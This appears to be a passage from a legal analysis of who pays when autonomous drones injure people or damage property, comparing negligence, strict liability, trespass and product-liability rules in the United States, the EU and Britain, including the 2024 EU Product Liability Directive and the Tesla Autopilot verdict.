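A claim is much easier to win with proof that the operator broke a safety rule. In many states, an unexcused breach is itself negligence if the rule is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of person. In other states, the breach is only evidence that the jury may weigh. Suppose a Part 107 pilot hovered a drone over a busy pavement, and the drone fitted none of the four categories for flight over people. Those categories exist to protect pedestrians from falling drones, so a pedestrian hit when the drone fell would have a strong case.

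Other breaches help the victim less. Remote ID exists to identify drones, so flying without it does not prove that the operator was careless about a falling propeller. An expired pilot certificate helps only slightly more, because the victim would still have to show that a pilot with a current certificate would have known or done something that could have prevented the crash.

An operator that followed every FAA rule can still be negligent, because safety rules are usually minimum standards. A Category 2 drone is allowed to hover over people, but a jury could decide that a careful operator would not have hovered it over a school playground in gusts close to its limit. An operator can also be negligent despite following normal industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for storm losses because their tugs lacked working radios, although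 most of the industry did not supply them. Juries still give weight to compliance with FAA rules, particularly if the FAA examined the precise risk that caused the injury.

### Whether federal law displaces the claim

The operator can also argue that federal law bars state injury claims. Courts look first at the text of the statutes. A company delivering under Part 135 might cite the federal ban on state rules about air carriers' prices, routes or services. But federal law also preserves other legal remedies, and it requires air carriers to insure against injuring people, which would make little sense if nobody could sue them. In *Hodges v. Delta Airlines* (1995), the appeals court let a passenger proceed with her claim over a case of rum that fell on her from an overhead bin.

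Courts then ask whether federal regulation covers the subject so fully that state law no longer applies, and they disagree on the answer. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a case about passengers hurt in turbulence, the Third Circuit appeals court held that federal law sets the standard of care for aviation safety, while state law still provides the damages. The Ninth Circuit looks at how fully federal rules cover the particular subject of the claim. In *Martin v. Midwest Express* (2009), it allowed a claim by a passenger who fell from an aircraft's stairs, because federal rules barely covered stairs.

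Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a drone operator's preemption argument is strongest if the complaint is that it flew over people at all, because the FAA regulates that in detail. The argument is much weaker if the complaint is that the operator ignored a technician's report. Even in the Third Circuit, the cyclist would not lose much, because Part 107 forbids careless or reckless flight that endangers other people, and similar wording applies to other aircraft. Most conduct that a state jury would call negligent also breaks that rule.

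A claim can also fail because it contradicts a specific federal decision. If the FAA approved a delivery route over a suburb after studying the alternatives, a verdict that no careful company would fly over houses would come close to cancelling the approval. Finding that the company should have grounded one faulty drone would not conflict with the approval in this way. Victims therefore have a stronger claim when they object to how a company flew than when they object to the service itself.

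### Reasonable care when software made the decision

Software cannot be negligent in law, so the victim must show that people were careless before or during the flight. The operator chose the software, decided where to use it, installed the updates and set the number of drones per employee. It may also have ignored repeated near misses with cables, or flown into low sun despite the manufacturer's warning that this blinded the camera. These are ordinary business decisions that a jury can judge without understanding neural networks.

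One test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. When a precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, P is the reduction in their probability.

Suppose a depot's 100 drones injure one person a year by hitting cables, at an average loss of $150,000. A separate radar monitor would prevent 80 per cent of these injuries, saving $120,000 a year. If the monitor costs $800 per drone per year, or $80,000 in all, a careful operator would install it. If it costs $2,000 per drone, or $200,000 in all, the operator can reasonably do without it, and anyone injured receives nothing in negligence, even though it was foreseeable that somebody would be hurt.

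The result also depends on whom the jury compares the operator with. In the earlier example of the radar and the cable, no human could have braked in time, so an operator compared with a careful human pilot would win easily. An operator compared with a careful company choosing among the systems on the market would have to explain why its drones lacked a radar. This second comparison is more sensible, since the company replaced the human pilot to get better or cheaper flying. An operator that bought approved software, stayed within its limits and tested each update has a good defence, which leaves the victim with a claim against the manufacturer.

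### Injuries so far

Few drone injuries have led to published judgments on who was at fault. At a wedding in California in 2016, a photography company's drone struck a guest, who lost the sight in one eye. In *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance v. Hollycal Production* (2018), a federal court decided only that the company's general insurance policy excluded the accident. In Seattle, a small drone hit a building during the 2015 Pride parade and fell on a woman, knocking her unconscious. A court sentenced the pilot to 30 days in jail for reckless endangerment. Neither case established the standard of care for operators of self-flying drones. Settlements are often confidential, so the small number of judgments is poor evidence that claims are rare.

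An accident at a light show in Orlando in December 2024 raised problems similar to those of autonomous flight. Several drones flying a programmed routine collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The National Transportation Safety Board reported early in its investigation that the show's position was misaligned and that the pilot had not sent the final settings file to every drone. A lawyer could present these errors as human carelessness. If the drones had instead drifted because of an unknown flaw in the positioning software, the boy's negligence claim against the operator would have been far weaker, even with the same injuries.

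### Should drone operators pay without fault?

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises American law, supported strict liability for ground damage in its second *Restatement of Torts*, mainly because falling aircraft can do grave harm and people below cannot protect themselves. Both reasons apply as much to the cyclist as to anyone under an airliner. She gained nothing from the flight, could not have chosen a street without drones overhead, and does not know what the software was doing.

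Economists also argue that the liability rule affects how many flights an operator makes. Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules encourage a company to take reasonable care, but only strict liability makes it pay for the accidents that remain. Suppose a fleet causes one death per million flight hours, which is SORA's target, and each flight lasts 15 minutes, so there is one death per four million flights. If the average award is $4 million, strict liability costs the operator $1 per flight. Under negligence, the operator avoids that cost whenever nobody can prove carelessness, so it has a reason to make flights that are worth less than the harm they do.

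The cost of proving negligence strengthens the case for strict liability. If the cyclist has an even chance of winning $60,000, her expected award is $30,000. If her engineering experts would cost $40,000, it would be rational for her not to sue, even if the operator had been careless. Strict liability would let her rely on a hospital record and a witness who saw the drone fall. It would not help with minor injuries if legal fees alone exceeded the damages, and it would not settle disputes over how badly she was hurt.

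The Washington Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), after a plane crash-landed on a property in Seattle. It rejected the Restatement's rule because flying had become too safe to count as abnormally dangerous and ordinary negligence law could deal with the remaining accidents. Drone companies can also point out that their aircraft weigh far less than a plane, carry no tank full of petrol and rarely kill anyone.

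Safety is a weaker argument against strict liability than it looks. If small drones do little harm, strict liability will cost their operators little. Some delivery drones are not small, and one as heavy as Amazon's MK30 could easily kill someone. The court also based its confidence in negligence law on crashes with a pilot, whose mistakes a jury can understand. As operators become more careful and software takes over, no one will be provably at fault in a growing share of accidents, and the victims of those accidents will recover nothing under negligence law.

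A better objection is that strict liability for drones alone could encourage more dangerous ways of delivering parcels. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued that the law should judge automated systems by negligence when they are safer than the people they replace, so as not to discourage their use. In Texas, a van driver who hits a cyclist is liable only if careless. If vans injure more people per parcel than drones do, a rule that raised the cost of drones but not vans could lead to more injuries. Germany avoids the problem by making the keepers of cars strictly liable too. Elsewhere, the strength of the objection depends on accident rates per parcel. Drone companies have the best data on these rates, but they also have an obvious interest in publishing only good results.

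On balance, strict liability is the better rule for deliveries over the public. It adds little cost if the flights are as safe as their operators say, and an operator can spread that cost over its customers, which an injured passer-by cannot do. The argument is much weaker for a bridge inspection on a closed site, where everyone nearby has agreed to be there and can negotiate over the risk. The Law Commission found no need to change Britain's strict liability for drones, so the reform debate in Britain is mostly about manufacturers. In most American states, only legislatures or state supreme courts could introduce strict liability.

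### Flights that intrude without hurting anyone

People under a delivery route may object to the flights even if nothing falls. Trespass is unlawful presence on someone's land, and the owner need not prove damage. Private nuisance is wrongful interference with someone's enjoyment of their land, for example by constant noise.

In England, a landowner controls the air only up to the height needed for ordinary use of the land and its buildings. The High Court decided this in *Bernstein v Skyviews* (1978), when it rejected a claim against a company that had photographed a house from a plane. Under section 76(1) of the 1982 Act, nobody can sue in trespass or nuisance just because an aircraft flew over at a reasonable height, as long as it complied with any Air Navigation Order. In *Trespass by aircraft*, the aviation lawyer Simon Phippard describes this exemption as part of an exchange in which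 landowners put up with ordinary flights but can claim under strict liability if a flight causes damage.

Two recent judgments on drones are hard to reconcile. In *Anglo-International Upholland v Wainwright* (2023), the owners of a derelict college wanted to stop flights to film videos that encouraged trespassers. The judge granted an injunction because no height was reasonable for flights with that purpose. In *MBR Acres v Curtin* (2025), a company that bred animals for medical testing sought an injunction against protesters' drones. The judge refused it, holding that the purpose of a flight was irrelevant and that the named defendant's flights, at 50 metres or more, had not interfered with the ordinary use of the site.

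*MBR Acres* is the more carefully reasoned of the two judgments and the more useful to delivery companies. Amazon's lowest normal cruising height in Texas is 180 feet, or about 55 metres, but neither judgment fixed a height at which trespass begins. Phippard also points out that if a flight is a trespass only when it interferes with the land, the statutory exemption is almost redundant. He thinks other considerations may apply to the traffic beside a depot, which is very different from a single flight at 55 metres.

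The exemption depends on compliance with Air Navigation Orders, but most rules on drones' height and distance from people are in an EU regulation that Britain retained. An operator could therefore break one of those rules and still argue that the exemption applies. Recommendation 30 of the Law Commission's report would make the exemption depend on compliance with all aviation legislation relevant to preventing intrusion, such as the rules on maximum height and the duty to end a flight that endangers people or property.

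This would deny the exemption to operators who break the rules, but it would not limit lawful flights. A depot could send 200 drones a day over the same garden, each at a permitted height, and the neighbour would still have no claim. The Commission expects later rules on altitude, data collection and the frequency of flights or descents to deal with such intrusion, and prefers them to extra conditions in the exemption. Regulation does have the advantage that it can limit flights over a whole neighbourhood, while a court considers one garden at a time. But until the government adopts such limits, neighbours must put up with the noise without compensation.

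American landowners have a less certain right to the air above their land, but no general exemption to overcome. In *Causby*, the chicken farm case, the Supreme Court did not decide how high a landowner's airspace extends. The second *Restatement of Torts* treats a flight as trespass only if it enters the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land and substantially interferes with the owner's use of it. A drone that hovers ten feet above a patio would probably meet both conditions. One that crosses at 200 feet for five seconds probably would not, but an owner whose land is crossed a hundred times a day could argue that the flights together substantially interfere with its use.

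Some lawmakers have preferred a fixed height. In 2018 a committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, proposed treating any unauthorised flight below 200 feet over private land as a trespass. Drone companies objected that they would need permission from every household on a route. The committee replaced the height limit with a list of factors, but the commission adopted neither version. Nevada lets a landowner sue over a flight below 250 feet if the drone has flown there before and the landowner has told its operator to stop. The state exempts many businesses with FAA approval if they do not unreasonably interfere with the use of the land, so most delivery companies could probably keep flying.

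A fixed line is easy to apply, but it would let one household block a route and would invite the objection that the state is regulating airspace. The factors avoid both problems but make outcomes hard to predict. A federal court had an opportunity to clarify the matter in *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017), in which a drone owner sued a Kentucky man who had shot down his drone. The owner asked the court to declare that the drone had been flying in federal airspace and was not trespassing. The court dismissed the case because a trespass dispute belonged in state court, and it did not decide who controlled the air above the man's garden.

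## Claims against the manufacturer and the software developer

A cyclist in Texas who is hit by a falling drone and cannot prove that its operator was careless could instead sue the drone's manufacturer or software developer. Such a claim mostly concerns the condition of the drone, so it suits accidents that happen when software is flying it, but it requires engineering evidence. The EU is about to make that evidence easier to get for products sold after 8 December 2026. American law varies by state, and British law rests on a 1987 statute written for physical goods.

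### Manufacturing faults, design defects and missing warnings

As a rough test, if a careful operator who followed the instructions would have had the same crash, the cause was probably a fault in the drone. If the operator took off in winds above the stated limit, its use of the drone was at least part of the cause. Lawyers usually divide faults in the drone into three types.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Suppose a factory worker fits a motor bearing badly and the motor seizes after 40 hours, while thousands of the same type keep running. The victim's expert can compare the broken motor with the drawings or with a good one.

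A design defect affects every drone of a model. If the obstacle detection system cannot detect wires, a drone that works as designed will still eventually hit a telephone cable. Comparing the drone with its design drawings does not prove the defect, so the expert has to explain why the design was inadequate.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger. Suppose raindrops on the lens block the camera's view and the manual does not mention rain. The warning would have gone to the operator, so in most American states the cyclist must show that the operator would have kept the drone on the ground if warned. That is difficult if the operator routinely ignored other warnings.

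Software makes it harder to tell manufacturing defects from design defects. Every copy of a program is the same, so a coding mistake normally affects the whole fleet and looks like a design defect. But if the engineers specified that the drone should brake 55 metres from an obstacle and a programmer typed 5.5, the drone departs from its intended design, just as a drone with a faulty motor does. The distinction matters in the United States, where the victim of a manufacturing defect need not show that a better design existed. It matters much less in the EU, which applies one test to every type of defect.

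### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. Its definition of "product" includes software, whether stored on the drone or run in the cloud. heise online's *Update for liability law* explains that under the German bill, it will no longer matter whether a physical component or a faulty line of code caused the damage.

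Several companies can be liable for the same crash:

| Company | Drone example | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Drone manufacturer | The firm whose name is on the drone | For any defect in the drone, including in components it built in or approved |
| Autonomy software developer | A supplier of obstacle-detection code | If its code was defective and made the drone defective |
| Company that builds drones for its own use | A delivery company that designs its own fleet | As a manufacturer, once it starts using the drone commercially in the EU |
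| Company that substantially modifies a drone | An inspection firm that replaces the flight software without the manufacturer's consent | As a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part it did not affect |
| Importer or authorised representative | The EU importer of a Chinese drone | Alongside the foreign manufacturer |
| Warehouse and dispatch firm | A firm that stores and ships the drones | Only if the EU has no importer or authorised representative |
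| Distributor | A drone shop | Only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

The rule on products for a company's own use is important for deliveries because a delivery company that builds its own drones may never sell one. Without this rule, it could argue that it had not placed anything on the market. The victim could sue the same company as both operator and manufacturer, on different grounds.

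The drone manufacturer and the software developer are each liable to the victim for the full amount. If the cyclist loses €80,000, she can collect all of it from either company, and the two companies must then divide the cost between themselves. This protects her if the developer is a start-up with no money.

Many drones run on open-source autopilot code that volunteers help to write. The European Union's directive does not apply to such software if people develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that builds this free code into a drone and sells the drone is liable for defects in the code, but the volunteers are not.

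A traffic management provider may be liable too. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, and a feed of other aircraft's positions looks very similar. But the drone manufacturer is liable for the feed only if it supplied the service or consented to its integration, and merely making the connection technically possible is not consent. If the operator chose the provider, the victim may have to claim against the provider directly and prove that the service was itself a product. Internet access does not count as a component, although a drone that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective for that reason.

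### The safety that people may expect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the cyclist believed. It also considers the product's design, instructions and foreseeable uses, and the safety rules that apply. Foreseeable uses include some misuse, such as when a tired employee loses concentration.

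A product that is otherwise defective remains defective even if it carries a warning. Even if a manufacturer prints "may not detect overhead cables" on the first page of the manual, people below a delivery route are still entitled to expect a drone sold for suburban deliveries to cope with suburban cables. However, the drone is not defective merely because a rival sells a better one or the manufacturer later improves its own.

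Two other provisions could help people hurt by drones. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider its failure to do so, which makes a parachute that fails to deploy easy to challenge. A court may also find a drone defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If a thousand identical drones run the same software, the first successful claim could therefore make the second much easier to prove.

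### Updates and systems that keep learning

The 1985 directive covered a product's condition on the day it went on the market. The new directive also covers the time afterwards, as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control.

If a drone detects cables well when it is sold in January 2027 but an update in August makes it miss them, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the drone was safe in January. The manufacturer is also liable if the drone became unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary update, for example to fix a security flaw that hackers had found. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that stops providing them while its drones are still flying takes a considerable risk. If the manufacturer supplied the update and the operator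 never installed it, the manufacturer has a good defence.

The same approach applies to software that changes its behaviour after the sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. For example, a drone might learn from hundreds of safe landings to fly lower over a certain garden, and then hit a new washing line. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the drone learned to do this after the sale, because the manufacturer chose to let it learn.

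This division of responsibility is sensible because the manufacturer is usually the only party that can correct the code on every drone. It also gives manufacturers a reason to freeze learned software before release and test each new version, which regulators already prefer.

### How a victim can prove the defect

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her considerably. Suppose the cyclist's accident happens in Hamburg with a drone sold in 2027. Germany makes the drone's keeper strictly liable, so for a broken collarbone she would have little reason to sue the manufacturer. If she is paralysed and loses €2 million, the keeper's strict liability is capped at a lump sum of €600,000. The manufacturer's liability cannot be capped, so the remaining €1.4 million depends on the product claim.

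The claimant first gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a photograph of the cable and a witness who saw the drone fly straight into it in clear weather. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include its tests on thin cables and the change log for the software. The manufacturer may have to compile a new document from its records, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. The court can also limit who sees any trade secrets in the evidence.

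If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the drone was defective. It also presumes a defect if the drone did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A drone that falls in calm weather for no visible reason has obviously malfunctioned. An obvious malfunction is harder to show when a drone flies smoothly into a cable, because the drone was following its software's instructions.

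The directive has a further presumption for a victim who faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, even after disclosure. She only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. She does not have to explain how the neural network works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. If the disclosed tests show that the software missed one in five cables of this type, she should succeed. Causation is also presumed when a product is proved defective and the damage is typical of the defect.

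The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. For example, it might show that a gust threw the drone into the cable after the software had detected the cable. To do so, it would have to produce the flight data, and the rule is largely intended to make manufacturers disclose that data.

The duty to disclose applies to the defendant, and the directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. A victim who has sued only the manufacturer therefore cannot use this procedure to get a flight log held by the operator.

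### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it did not put the product on the market, or that the defect probably arose later from something outside its control. It also has a defence if the law required the feature that made the product defective. Passing approval is not enough for this defence. If a drone's obstacle detector misses cables, the manufacturer cannot rely on EASA having accepted its evidence on obstacle detection, because no rule required that flaw.

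The software developer has its own defence if the defect comes from the drone's design or from the drone manufacturer's instructions. For example, if the developer specified a camera with 4,000 pixels across the image and the manufacturer fitted one with 1,000 to save money, the developer can argue that the defect was in the drone rather than the code.

The most disputed defence concerns development risks. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time it controlled the product was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small company cannot rely on its own ignorance. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted that its network would miss a cable with Christmas lights on it. This argument ought to fail in most cases, because engineers have long known that networks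 can fail on objects missing from their training data, and a test with a decorated cable would have revealed the problem, even if nobody thought of running it.

Fault by others does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a hacker exploited a weakness in a defective drone, or the operator ignored an alarm, the manufacturer must still pay in full. The victim's own fault can reduce her damages or defeat the claim. No contract, including one signed by the operator, can limit the manufacturer's liability to her.

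The injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after that particular drone went on the market. If the drone was sold in January 2027 and hits them in June 2036, they have about seven months to sue, not three years. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but a routine software update does not.

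### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many will miss it. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

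Germany has since joined the first group. Its new law takes effect on 9 December and is the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software maker.

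In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely directly on the directive against a private manufacturer. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this general rule in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Even so, the victim may not know whether software counts as a product.

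Even the countries that meet the deadline will have different rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept the development risk defence or plan to, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out. Reed Smith says that Finland and Sweden use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to use the last presumption. The directive does not clearly allow the milder wording, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

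Products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, however late the accident. If two identical drones each hit a cyclist in 2029, the legal results could therefore differ if only one of the drones went on the market before that date. A major software update might bring the older drone under the new rules, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification.

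### Damage to a bridge

The directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Suppose an inspection drone's software misjudges its distance from a cable-stayed bridge, and the drone tears the covering of a cable, so that pieces fall on the road below.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian's broken arm | Yes |
| A commuter's dented car | Yes |
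| A self-employed courier's injuries | Yes |
| The courier's van, used only for work | No |
| The highway authority's repair bill | No |
| Tolls lost while the bridge is closed | No |

The bridge has probably suffered the most expensive damage, but its owner gets nothing under the directive. European legislators chose this because the directive exists to protect people, and a highway authority can bargain and insure in ways that a pedestrian cannot. That reasoning is fair for the inspection firm, since the owner hired it, but much less convincing for a delivery drone that crashes into the bridge, because the owner has no contract with anyone involved.

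The owner's best claim is therefore often against the operator, under the inspection contract or a national rule of strict liability for aircraft. Germany's strict liability rule covers property damage, up to the cap for the accident. The owner can also sue the manufacturer under national fault-based law, which the directive leaves intact. German courts have made such claims easier since a 1968 case about a faulty chicken vaccine, in which the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault.

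France has gone further and applied strict product liability to business property. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), a case about a generator that caught fire in a Lyon hospital, the Court of Justice held that the old directive did not prevent this. It is unclear whether France can keep the rule under the new directive, although the new text also preserves compensation under other liability regimes. A bridge owner that operates in several countries may therefore have different rights in each.

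### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault, which the product directive does not cover. Courts could have ordered companies that supplied or used a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If a victim proved fault, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Both individuals and companies could have used these rules.

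A bridge owner suing a drone manufacturer for negligence would have benefited from both, as would a victim who accused an operator of carelessness in a country without strict liability for drones. These claimants now depend on national rules of evidence, which vary widely.

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That reply is weak for drones, because the AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not make anyone compensate a victim, and aviation products are exempt from most of it. A stronger argument against revival is that strict liability for operators, which several member states already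 have, would help victims more than any presumption about fault.

### Design defects in American courts

In the United States, product liability is state law. Bystanders can generally sue even though they did not buy the product. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Unlike the EU directive, American law also covers business property, so the owner of a damaged bridge can sue the drone's manufacturer in tort.

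States use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and the victim usually must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Texas requires proof of a safer design that was economically and technically feasible at the time. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

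The consumer expectations test suits a drone that falls on a pavement for no apparent reason. It works badly when a drone fails to detect a cable, because ordinary people have no settled idea of how far away a drone should detect a wire against the sun. California lets victims use either test, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to matters within everyday experience. When a California court weighs risks and benefits instead, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater, which leaves the victim with much less to prove.

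Suppose a radar would add $600 to each of 5,000 drones, or $3 million in all, and would prevent 30 injuries over the life of the fleet. At $150,000 each, those injuries cost $4.5 million, so leaving out the radar looks like a defect. Now suppose the radar's weight forces operators to carry smaller parcels and fly more often, and the extra flights cause 12 injuries of other kinds, costing $1.8 million. The net saving drops to $2.7 million, which is less than the radar's cost, so the manufacturer can defend its design. An expert who proposes an alternative design has to consider the whole aircraft, not just the part that failed.

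### Software and component suppliers in the United States

Courts readily treat faulty software inside a physical product as a defect in that product, and the same reasoning applies to drones. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Camry that sped out of control, after an expert examined the source code of its electronic throttle.

Product liability is less certain for a developer that sells only code. The third *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability, defines a product as tangible property but extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge allowed product claims against a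 chatbot company to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The older cases on flight charts are probably the best guide for drones. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit treated a pilot's chart as a product and its publisher as strictly liable, even though the error came from a landing procedure the government had designed. A digital map that sends a drone into a tower is much more like that chart than a bail algorithm, and navigation code guides the aircraft even more directly than a map does.

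If the code is a product, the developer is a component supplier. Under the *Restatement*, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating a sound component and the integration made the finished product defective. A company that sells a general-purpose vision module to anyone is usually not liable for a defect caused by integrating it into a drone. A developer probably is liable for such a defect if its engineers spent six months adjusting the module to that drone's camera and brakes. Autonomy software often needs that kind of adjustment.

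In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would remove much of this doubt by classifying AI systems as products and letting victims sue their developers under federal law. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some claims when professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

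### The effect of FAA approval on a product claim

Regulatory approval helps a manufacturer but rarely decides the case. Under the *Restatement*, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule is defective, but one that complies can still be defective. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), which followed the crash of a small Cessna, the Third Circuit held that the FAA's approval of an engine design did not displace state product liability law. The same court had held in *Abdullah* that federal law sets the standard of care for flying. It distinguished the two cases because the FAA regulates how people fly much more completely than how manufacturers design aircraft.

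Manufacturers have a stronger defence in Texas. State law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design if it met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, or if a federal agency approved it after fully considering its risks and benefits. The victim can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the standard was inadequate.

A type certificate might meet the second condition. A declaration under the proposed Part 108 is less likely to, because the manufacturer would do most of the assessment itself. It would be odd if a company could bar a claim that its drone was unsafe by relying on its own statement that the drone was safe. A manufacturer that pays for full certification may therefore get some protection in court that competitors that only file declarations lack.

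### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

No American jury seems to have divided blame between a drone's software and the person watching the drone. The nearest case concerns a car. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and kept his foot on the accelerator while he bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

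In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The victims' losses came to $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

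The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. A drone manufacturer could face the same argument if its software works only in dry weather but the drone can still take off in rain. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by blocking takeoff in rain, but not by issuing a written warning. Records also mattered at the trial, where an expert for the victims recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find.

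The percentages are hard to apply to drones. McGee was driving one car and could have looked up, whereas a remote pilot with a dozen drones may have had no real chance to act, so a jury should blame the pilot less. Much of that blame could move to the delivery company rather than the manufacturer, because the company is a professional customer that chose how many drones to give each employee. One verdict is also weak evidence of what juries will do, and in 2023 two California juries found for Tesla in cases about Autopilot.

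The case shows how much the rule for sharing liability matters. In Florida, each party pays only its own percentage of the victim's losses, so the victim loses two-thirds of the compensation if the driver has no money. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer would owe the full $129 million and would have to recover the driver's share from the driver. Texas is in between, since a defendant there normally pays only its share unless it was more than half responsible.

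### Britain's 1987 Act

In Great Britain, Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which came from the EU's 1985 directive, makes producers strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it is not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including components, and expressly counts aircraft as goods, so it covers a drone with bad software installed at the factory.

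Downloaded software may not count as goods. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge considered that a disk containing a program was goods but that the program alone was not. That case was about contracts, but lawyers still cite the distinction, although it makes little sense for a drone that gets its code over the air. A victim who sues the developer of a downloaded program could lose on this point before the court considers whether the program was dangerous.

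Updates cause a second problem because the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. In the earlier example of the drone that was safe in January and missed cables after an August update, a British manufacturer could argue that the drone was sound when supplied and that the update was not a product. If both arguments succeed, the victim has no strict liability claim against the manufacturer and has to prove negligence. The Act also contains none of the EU's new presumptions.

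The 1987 Act excludes claims for property damage of £275 or less and damage to business property, so a bridge owner cannot use it. The bridge owner can rely instead on strict liability under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act. Most injured people in Britain can also use section 76, so they need not sue the manufacturer. The weaknesses of the 1987 Act matter mainly when the drone's owner cannot pay, or when the victim was partly to blame and a claim under section 76 may fail.

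The Law Commission began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025, with particular attention to digital products and AI, and planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Any new statute is probably years away. Britain could copy the EU directive, which would spare manufacturers a second set of rules, or first see how European courts handle the presumptions. It has little reason to wait on updates and downloaded software, since nobody has offered a good argument for making a victim's rights depend on how the code reached the drone.

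According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026. Once it does, a person hit by a drone with a faulty update will be able to use the EU's presumptions against the drone's manufacturer in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

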